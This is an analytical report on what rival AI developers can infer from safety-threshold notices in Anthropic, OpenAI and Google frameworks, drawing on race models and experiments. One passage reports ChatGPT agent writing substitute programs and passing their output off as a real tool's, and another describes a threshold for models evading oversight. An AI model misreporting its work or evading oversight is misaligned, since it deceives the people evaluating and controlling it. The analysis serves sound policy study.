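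Some capability thresholds concern AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has one for a model that Google has used to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates, and another for a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A notice that a model had crossed either threshold would suggest that Google's lead was about to grow, which a compute notice cannot show.

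### The main public cases

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels. Google's framework has Critical Capability Levels, with lower "alert thresholds" used to detect when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

| Model and date of notice | What the developer concluded | Had it released the model? | What it published at the time |
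| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards | Released with the notice | Report on the safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of High capability in biology, but treated as High | Released with the notice | Detailed test results |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Released the same month | Test results in all risk areas |
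| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity | Released with the notice | Detailed test results |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Able to find and exploit serious software flaws | No, selected partners only | 244-page report with benchmark scores |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity | No | Definition of the threshold and new safeguards, no scores |
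| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical capability reached | No, but released two days later | Some test results |

Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, which guards against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said its policy required these safeguards for any model not shown to be sufficiently far below the capability threshold, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed it. Anthropic's accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), concentrated on the safeguards, so a rival learned more about Anthropic's security than about the model.

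OpenAI was similarly cautious about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use other software. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that earlier models were already close to this threshold and that a series of small improvements could together take a model across it. Three weeks later, OpenAI applied the same label to GPT-5, with the same caveat. It has since treated the label as routine, so rivals could learn very little from later notices at this threshold.

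OpenAI used three cybersecurity tests with "canary" thresholds, scores above which it could no longer rule out High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the tests lacked the defences and clutter of real networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" without that qualification in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

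Google has reported alerts more often than crossings of a critical level. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the cyber alert threshold, but Google confirmed that neither had reached the critical level. Deep Think also set off a CBRN alert. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN critical level, then concluded that it had not. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records another cyber alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no crossing.

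Claude Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic presented evidence of what the model had already done. By 7 April 2026, it had reportedly found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners access so that they could fix flaws first. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, dates its first internal use to 24 February. Rivals therefore got official notice six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model, although drafts had leaked in between.

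Of these cases, OpenAI's August statement about Astra comes closest to a bare threshold notice. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It named an unreleased model and gave no scores. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

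### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

A developer may apply the same safeguards whether it says "the model has this capability" or "we cannot rule it out", but a rival should draw different conclusions from the two statements. Suppose, for example, that a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a new model is far below a threshold, a 30 per cent chance that it is just below, and a 20 per cent chance that it has the capability.

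A strict developer gives notice only when its tests demonstrate the capability. It does this for 90 per cent of models that have the capability, 5 per cent of those just below the threshold, and none of those far below. A precautionary developer gives notice whenever it can't exclude the capability. That covers every model that has it, 90 per cent of those just below, and 5 per cent of those far below. By Bayes' rule:

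P(capability | strict notice) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.92

P(capability | precautionary notice) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.40

| Rival's belief about the model | Before | Strict developer: notice | Strict developer: silence | Precautionary developer: notice | Precautionary developer: silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far below the threshold | 50% | 0% | 62% | 5% | 94% |
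| Just below | 30% | 8% | 35% | 55% | 6% |
| Has the capability | 20% | 92% | 2% | 40% | 0% |

After the precautionary notice, the rival still thinks the model probably lacks the capability, but it is 95 per cent sure that the model is at least close to having it, up from 50 per cent. If the rival mainly wants to know whether it is falling behind, that may be enough. The rival can also infer more from the absence of a notice when the developer is precautionary, because such a developer would almost certainly have given notice of a model anywhere near the threshold.

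The Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex cases belong in the precautionary columns. A rival who read only Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex might have used the strict column and been far too confident.

A later statement can resolve the doubt. Suppose a precautionary developer tests the model again, with tests as reliable as the strict developer's and independent of its own earlier ones. If the developer confirms the capability, as OpenAI did with Astra after 25 days, the rival's belief that the model has it rises from 40 to 93 per cent. If the developer withdraws the warning, as Google did with Deep Think, that belief falls to 7 per cent. The rival should still think there is an 85 per cent chance that the model is just below the threshold, so the withdrawal doesn't return the rival's beliefs to what they were before the warning.

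Rivals also learn much less from a notice when they have had advance warning. OpenAI described its preparations for High capability in biology a month before ChatGPT agent came out. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI expected models to cross the cyber threshold "in the near future". A rival who was 80 per cent sure of a notice after reading this would have gained only 0.3 bits from it, compared with 1.0 bit from the precautionary notice in the illustration and 2.4 bits from the strict one.

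A rival may suspect that a developer is exaggerating. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If the precautionary developer in the illustration gave notice for half of its models that were far below the threshold, perhaps for publicity, the rival would be only 28 per cent confident in the capability after a notice. This scenario describes Mythos poorly, because Anthropic had found specific flaws that the affected software makers could check.

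### Comparing notices from different companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have thresholds for help with dangerous weapons, but they define them differently. OpenAI asks whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google asks whether a model would help "low to medium resourced actors" enough, in specified scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale. Whether a model crosses Google's threshold therefore depends partly on how likely people are to misuse it and how much damage would follow, and this could change even if the model doesn't.

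Google revised its framework in September 2025 to reflect real-world harm more closely. Gemini 3 Pro then stayed below the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Yet Google found Gemini 3 Pro significantly better than earlier models on a set of biology tests, with no significant change on a separate virology test. A rival who tracked only the alerts would have thought Google's models had become less capable in biology.

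The cyber labels are no easier to compare. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's canary thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. Gemini 3 Pro passed Google's alert threshold, but Google reported that it had not reached the critical level. A rival comparing the labels would put OpenAI a level ahead, although both models had passed a warning threshold and neither company had shown that its model had the full capability. OpenAI's model may well have been better at hacking, but the labels don't establish that.

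The underlying tests don't settle the question either. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set but completed none of the 13 in its newer set from start to finish. OpenAI used different challenges and counted some as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 attempts. OpenAI's own results are also hard to compare over time, because it replaced its hacking challenges in 2025 and noted that models scored roughly 30 to 50 per cent lower on the new set.

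The date of a notice can also mislead, because OpenAI and Google could train equally capable models on the same day and give notice months apart. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models rated High, but during development for those rated Critical. That helps explain why OpenAI's High notices came at launch but its first Critical notice came 27 days before launch. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, though it may skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers.

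The companies have tried to agree on common standards. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes leading developers, described an emerging consensus on the main cyber thresholds and how to test for them. But the framework Google published two months later still defines its cyber threshold by expected harm, while OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do.

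#### Changes to the policies in 2026

All three companies changed their approach during 2026, which makes new notices harder to compare with old ones. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy in February, with regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap for its safety work. The newest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It has a long section on the content, redaction and external review of Risk Reports, and puts its notes on ASLs in an appendix. Rivals may therefore see fewer announcements like the one for Opus 4 and more long reports, which make a crossing harder to date. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks the reports make Anthropic more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

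Google's current version, from April, adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that fall short of severe. One of them applies when a model is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Because this threshold is defined by what Google can't rule out, a rival who learns that a model has crossed it can't tell how much that reflects the model's capability and how much it reflects Google's caution. Google also aims to tell governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but rivals wouldn't necessarily hear about it.

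Eleven days after the first Astra notice, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its April 2025 framework to cover training as well as deployment. It has also written a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, which it says applies parts of the older one. On 18 November it set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These included training without an internet connection and a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. It is unclear whether OpenAI has also changed what counts as High or Critical.

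### What the accompanying documents give away

A rival can often learn much more from a model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and safety tests, than from the notice. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings under the framework with each frontier release. These findings include which thresholds a model did not reach, information that compute rules rarely make public. For example, rivals learned from the GPT-5.3-Codex card that OpenAI did not consider the model High in AI self-improvement.

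The same card suggests that the step to High in cybersecurity was smaller than the new label implied. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to find and exploit flaws in web applications, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance. The third test, of complete attacks on a simulated network, may have shown a larger gain. Still, a rival who knew only that one release was rated "not High" and the next "High" could have inferred a large gain in capability.

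System cards also show where a model is weak. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten biology questions that required searching the literature and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But when SecureBio asked it to use a protein-design tool, it failed to install the tool, wrote substitute programs and reported their output as the tool's. A rival building a similar product would have found these details far more useful than the "High" rating.

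Anthropic released the capability notice for Mythos together with performance data. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card with benchmark results, its first for a model it had not made commercially available, and that Mythos broadly outperformed the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. As Ding points out, readers therefore learned about some of the model's performance directly, so the episode doesn't show how much they would have inferred from the notice alone.

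With Astra, rivals had to wait 25 days for results. OpenAI then reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Rivals now had some idea of how much the model had improved, as well as knowing that it had crossed the threshold.

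OpenAI's explanations of its safeguards also revealed part of its training schedule. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored model use. In September, it announced that the large run had restarted on 28 August and some smaller experiments were still on hold. Further training of an existing model needs no new EU notification, so even public filings would probably have revealed none of this.

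## Does learning of a crossing make rivals race harder?

A rival that learns of a crossing is likely to race harder if it thinks it is close behind and can still catch up. If it thinks it can't catch up, it may slow down or drop out. Economic models produce both reactions, and there is a little evidence for each. A threshold notice usually doesn't show how big the lead is, so a rival often can't tell which reaction makes sense.

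A developer can race harder by doing research sooner, by doing more of it, or by skimping on safety to save time. The best-known models of AI races are about safety, while most economic work on research races is about research effort. Hardly any of this work deals with notices that a developer has crossed a threshold, so applying it here takes some guesswork.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a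 disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ, the upper limit on capability, is high, capability usually decides who wins the race.

The model has three versions, which differ in what the teams know. With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. With private information, it knows its own but not the others'. With public information, everyone knows everything. For two teams, the equilibrium safety levels, none of which can exceed 1, are:

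No information: μ / (2e)

Private information: x / (1 + e), for a team with capability x

Public information: Δ / e, for the leading team, where Δ is its lead in capability

Under public information and an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it took more precautions, the other team could overtake it by taking fewer. The table gives the overall risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

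| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public information is usually the most dangerous, because the leader takes big risks whenever the second team is close. With private information, a team takes big risks only if its own capability is low, and such a team wins only if the other team's capability is also low. As μ grows, that combination becomes rare much faster than close races do. Public information is safer than private only when enmity and μ are both low.

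More competitors make a race under public information riskier. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk rises from 42 per cent with two teams to 67 per cent with five.

#### When luck matters

The assumption that the highest score always wins is a strong one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a probability. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and each again has a performance, k, equal to its capability minus its safety level. The chance that state i beats state j is:

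P(i wins) = e^(m × k_i) / (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j))

Here e is about 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 in performance wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Public information has two opposing effects in this version. States that discover they are far apart compete less and can take more safety precautions, while states that discover they are close cut corners. With low decisiveness, the first effect is stronger and public information is safer than private. With high decisiveness and strong enmity, the second can be stronger, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In the main worked example, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at an m of 6, so the earlier warning about public information holds only if a state with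 a lead of 0.2 wins more than about three races in four.

This is because cutting corners gains a state little when luck matters. Two evenly matched states that can see each other quickly raise their safety levels as decisiveness falls. States that can't see each other raise theirs more slowly, because the weaker ones still hope a gamble will succeed.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. A lead in training compute alone doesn't look very decisive, since GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a field matures and developers learn how reliably effort turns into results. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous, whatever the states know, if the loser can cause a disaster too. That assumption fits the AI industry better, because the runner-up also releases its models.

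They use the Cold War to illustrate both effects of information. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, when the United States had given its satellite programme a low priority. The Americans had a satellite in orbit four months later. Also in autumn 1957, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He gave no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

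The missile boast resembles a threshold notice in that it led the Americans to believe they were behind but left them to imagine by how much. But these cases are weak evidence for the model. Sputnik went up on a Soviet missile, so the Americans received both signals at almost the same time. They also kept building missiles after they learned they were ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965, which a mistaken fear of being behind can't explain.

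### Where a yes-or-no notice fits

Nobody appears to have solved either model for a yes-or-no signal. A threshold notice lies between the extremes of no information and public information. Developers know roughly what their own capabilities are, so the most natural starting point is the private information case, with the notice adding one fact about a rival.

Suppose a laggard sees the leader cross 10^26 FLOP. If the laggard has used 10^25, it now knows that it is at least ten times behind in training compute. Cutting corners on safety is unlikely to close that gap, so both models imply that it should ease off. Now suppose the laggard has used 9 × 10^25. Under the prior from the earlier illustration, centred on 6.3 × 10^25, it thought it was probably slightly ahead. After the notice, it thinks it is probably behind by a factor of 2.4. It still has a chance of winning, so it has good reason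 to cut corners.

When a leader learns that a laggard has crossed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it learns the maximum size of its lead. A leader that has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is at most 1.5 times ahead and may not be ahead at all, so it will be tempted to hurry. A leader that has used 5 × 10^27 FLOP could still be 50 times ahead and has little reason to change its plans. The leader may also learn of the crossing too late to protect its lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an early paper on research races, showed that if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds.

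The model of Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate the remaining case, in which both developers have crossed. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and the threshold is 1, so each team has an even chance of being above it. Every crossing leads to a public notice, and each team also knows its own capability.

Without notices, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. Once both teams have given notice, each knows that the other's capability is between 1 and 2, and the equilibrium safety level falls to (x − 1)/2. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore cuts its safety level from 0.75 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster doubles from 33 to 67 per cent. This happens even though neither team has learned that it is behind. Each team could be more cautious before because its opponent might have been weak, and the notices rule that out.

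If neither team gives notice, the risk is also 67 per cent, because each then knows that the other is between 0 and 1. Neither team gives notice a quarter of the time, and both do a quarter of the time, so these two outcomes together contribute 33 percentage points to the overall risk, which equals the whole risk without notices. There is also some risk when only one team has crossed, because the two teams may be just either side of the threshold. The notices therefore make this race more dangerous.

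This result depends on the highest score always winning. With more luck in the race, the notices might well make it safer. The result also depends on the teams learning something new from the notices. If each team were already sure that the other had crossed, as OpenAI and Google would be at the EU's threshold, they would have cut their precautions before any notice arrived. Both models also cover only a single round. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) found that in a race with many rounds, seeing a rival's internal progress sooner can help firms hold back, because they can quickly punish one that speeds up.

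### When a safety warning hints at progress

Ding studied how disclosure affects effort, using a model of safety warnings. A laboratory tests its model and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage. It can publish a warning, which proves the danger without revealing the stage, or stay silent. One rival then chooses whether to keep its planned pace or accelerate.

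Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning hints at progress. If the laboratory is advanced, the rival has more to gain by accelerating, because it might otherwise lose a market that it could still win. But the warning also confirms a danger, which makes rushing more costly. The rival accelerates only if it thinks the probability that the laboratory is advanced is at least:

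u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

In this formula, v_H is what the rival gains by accelerating if the laboratory is advanced, and v_L is what it gains if not. c is the ordinary cost of accelerating, and h is the extra risk once the danger is certain.

Among laboratories with dangerous findings, let q be the share that are advanced. The main theorem is that voluntary warnings lead to pursuit only if q is greater than u. This means a warning provokes the rival only if learning of a randomly chosen dangerous finding would also provoke it.

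In the paper's numerical example, q is 0.7 and u is 0.6, so the condition holds. After a compulsory report of a randomly chosen finding, the rival would be 70 per cent sure that the laboratory was advanced and would always accelerate. After a voluntary warning, the rival accelerates only 60.61 per cent of the time.

The difference comes from what laboratories choose to withhold. In the example, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units if rivals pursue it and a less advanced one loses 1, because the advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead. Reporting brings a benefit of 4 units, and its cost varies at random between 0 and 12. With a reporting cost of 3 and the same evidence of danger, a less advanced laboratory issues the warning but an advanced one does not. Overall, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with dangerous findings report them, against 28 per cent of the others.

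The rival knows this and discounts the warning. If it accelerated after every warning, advanced laboratories would report only 8 per cent of the time and others 25 per cent. A warning would then mean a 44 per cent chance that the laboratory was advanced, too low to justify accelerating. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds would report equally often, and the chance would be 70 per cent, more than enough to justify it. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after some warnings, just often enough to keep the chance at 60 per cent, where it is indifferent between accelerating and not.

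#### Paying for more warnings

A government might want to reward laboratories for reporting dangers. The table shows what happens in the same example as the reward grows. Even with no reward, a laboratory gains 0.75 units from a warning, because defenders can use the warning to prevent an accident that would also harm the laboratory.

| External reward | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Pursuit after a warning | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
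| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A larger reward brings more warnings and makes each one more likely to provoke the rival. In the first three rows, the rival's belief after a warning stays at 60 per cent. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or how advanced the reporting laboratories were, would see no sign that the race had intensified. In this example, the reward makes accidents less likely until it exceeds 4.2 units, after which the warnings cause more harm by prompting the rival to pursue than they prevent.

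The exact figure of 60 per cent holds only for a single rival whose cost of accelerating is known. If rivals have different costs, their belief rises a little with the reward, but warnings and pursuit still increase together. Adding a confidential reporting channel beside the public one sharply reduces pursuit.

#### From warnings to notices

Most threshold notices are compulsory, so they resemble the random report more than the voluntary warning. If the law requires every developer that crosses a threshold to report it, a rival has no reason to suspect that the most advanced developers are keeping quiet, or to discount the notice. A capability notice under a company's own policy is closer to the voluntary case, since the company designs the tests and decides how to present the results.

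A compute notice also doesn't confirm any particular danger, which is the part of the warning that restrains the rival. In the example, if a danger was confirmed, the rival would accelerate only if it was at least 60 per cent sure of the laboratory's progress. If the rival was sure there was no danger, 30 per cent would be enough. When a danger is unconfirmed, the threshold is somewhere between the two. The same evidence of progress is therefore more likely to make the rival accelerate when it comes from a compute notice than when it comes from a warning.

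But the crossing has to come as some surprise, because a company that already expected it will have planned for it. The rival in the example starts with only a 22 per cent belief that the laboratory is advanced, and plans to keep to its normal pace.

Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large to close, the rival would gain less by accelerating against a more advanced laboratory, so news of progress would discourage it from accelerating.

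### When progress discourages rivals

Much of the economics of research races is about this kind of discouragement. In some early models of patent races, a firm drops out immediately if it knows its rival has even the slightest advantage, because it would be spending money on a race it expects to lose. The effect is weaker when progress depends partly on luck, but a follower may still spend less than the leader and fall further behind.

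A leader might then want rivals to know about its progress. In Gill's (2008) model of a patent contest, the leading innovator sometimes publishes intermediate results to show that it is committed to the project and so persuade a rival to quit, even though the results help the rival technically. If development is cheap, the leader can deter the rival without disclosing anything.

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't revealed one and research is costly. A rival is easier to deter when research is expensive. Ding writes that Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealed progress makes a rival stop its research. Ding also describes a model by Shao and colleagues (2026) in which news of a milestone discourages the rival by showing that the leader is further ahead, but encourages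 it by showing that the technology is feasible. Firms in that model disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes Choi's model of a two-stage race in which nobody knows how hard the first stage is. One firm's success in that stage always helps the other, because it suggests that the stage is easier than they feared. Rivals learn little about feasibility from a compute notice, since everyone knows that a company with enough chips can carry out 10^26 operations. They can learn much more from a capability notice. Before April 2026, a developer might have doubted that any model could find thousands of serious software flaws, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos removed that doubt.

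Two models nearly match the case where rivals learn only whether a developer has crossed a threshold. In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025), a leading firm decides whether to announce that it has applied for a patent, partly to influence the follower's research. In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2024) studied a leader who has made one of two necessary breakthroughs and a chaser who has made none. They compared a contest whose organiser announces the chaser's first breakthrough at once with one whose organiser hides it until the end. The first contest is almost exactly the case of a leader who sees a laggard cross a threshold. However, their leader is biased towards the present and tends to put off work, so it may react differently from a company that plans its training runs months ahead.

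Whether a notice discourages AI developers depends largely on whether they think second place is worth having. The patent models assume that the winner takes everything or nearly everything. In AI, several companies sell similar models, and the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. A company that expects to match a rival's new ability within half a year has no reason to quit when it learns of the crossing. Ding's assumption that rivals can still contest a lead seems closer to the truth for the best-funded developers. But a small company may well decide to build something else when it learns that another competitor has passed 10^26 FLOP.

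### What players do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of information by running the same contest with and without it. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) did this with 96 students at Purdue University. Two players competed over ten periods for a prize of $10. In each period, a player could pay $1 to draw an innovation of random quality, and the player with the best draw at the end won. Every student played eight contests seeing only their own results and eight also seeing the best score so far.

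With private results, the two players together averaged 8.50 draws per contest. With the public leaderboard, they averaged 7.54, about 11 per cent fewer, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Leaders who could see that they were ahead mostly stopped paying for draws. Followers kept buying them much more often than leaders did, as the table shows for the public contests.

| Best score so far | Period | Leaders who drew | Followers who drew | Followers predicted to draw |
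| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 or lower | 6 | 21% | 48% | 55% |
| 15 or lower | 10 | 20% | 63% | 100% |
| Above 15 | 6 | 4% | 37% | 26% |
| Above 15 | 10 | 6% | 39% | 21% |

A high leading score therefore discouraged followers, but less than the theory predicted. The theory also predicted a much larger drop in total effort, from 8.36 draws to 6.34. If companies behave like these students, discouragement models will overstate how readily a follower gives up.

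The direction of the overall effect depends on the contest's rules. The theory in the same paper implies that a leaderboard would increase effort if the contest were long enough, because a follower would have more time to catch up. Hudja and colleagues summarise other studies, whose results vary. Deck and Kimbrough found that withholding information led to better innovation in a setting where a rival's lack of success was evidence that the innovation might be impossible. Ludwig and Lünser found that feedback changed when people worked but not how much they did in total. Lemus and Marshall estimated a model from contests on Kaggle, a data science website, and their simulations suggested that leaderboards increased both the number of entries and the quality of the winner.

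A leaderboard shows the leader's exact score, which is much more than a threshold notice shows. A closer test would tell players only that the best score had passed a threshold, such as 15.

#### Experiments with full information

In other experiments, players could see everything, so the results show how people react to their position but not what would change if it were hidden. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested most when they were tied, less when they were ahead and least when they were behind. In the leaderboard experiment, followers put in more effort than leaders. The results probably differ because one lucky draw could put a follower in front in the leaderboard contest, while a follower in a patent race has to catch up step by step. Frontier AI has features of both, since building enough data centers takes years but a new training method can wipe out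 a lead in compute.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is one of the few studies to test the trade-off between safety and speed directly. It analyses the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who got furthest won a prize of 100 units. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Both players could see each other's moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

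Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. In one version of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely by about 80 per cent when the two were level and that player had last played safe. If both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. These results fit the idea that people cut corners when they fear falling behind.

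The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and attitudes to risk to predict players' choices, but the data supported neither hypothesis. They found the patterns about opponents and leads only afterwards, while exploring the data. The effect of being ahead was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. Players also copied unsafe choices that they could see directly, whereas rivals can learn from a threshold notice that a developer has progressed but not whether it took fewer precautions to get there.

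### How companies have reacted

The best field evidence comes from drug development. Zhang (2023) studied how companies changed their research spending after a competitor announced that it had started an early clinical trial in the same area of medicine. The announcement is a good parallel to a compute notice because rivals learn that a costly project has reached a definite stage, but not whether it will succeed.

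Zhang's paper, *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that companies invested less in R&D after disclosures from strong rivals and more after disclosures from weak ones. It interprets this as a mix of deterrence and encouragement, which also varied with the strength of the reacting company. If AI developers behave the same way, they would race harder after notices from newcomers than after notices from leading companies. Rivals also learn the most from newcomers' notices.

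Drug companies may be an imperfect guide to AI developers because they chose whether and when to make these announcements, and a strong company may have made one just when it expected to deter rivals. A patent can also keep a drug that finishes second off the market for years, while an AI model that finishes second can still find customers.

#### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes rumour

AI itself has one well-documented case of a company reacting to news about a competitor. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the company then set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones, and eventually concentrated on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The group of agents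 that solved the problem had about 10,000 working at once, and it reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents had started.

The rumour was much like a threshold notice, in that OpenAI heard that a competitor had achieved something but not exactly what. OpenAI overestimated the achievement. When it contacted the two people whose work the rumour was about, an Anthropic employee and a professor at New York University, it still believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI would arguably have reacted less strongly if the rumour had been more precise.

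It is less clear how much of the effort the rumour caused. OpenAI gives two reasons for starting: the rumour and a sudden improvement in its own model, which it had been training since 28 August. It says it focused on Navier–Stokes after its own agents had solved a version of the Euler problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported the same start date and rumour, but relied on the company's account. The professor, Tristan Buckmaster, told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after hearing about his work. On that account, the news redirected research already under way.

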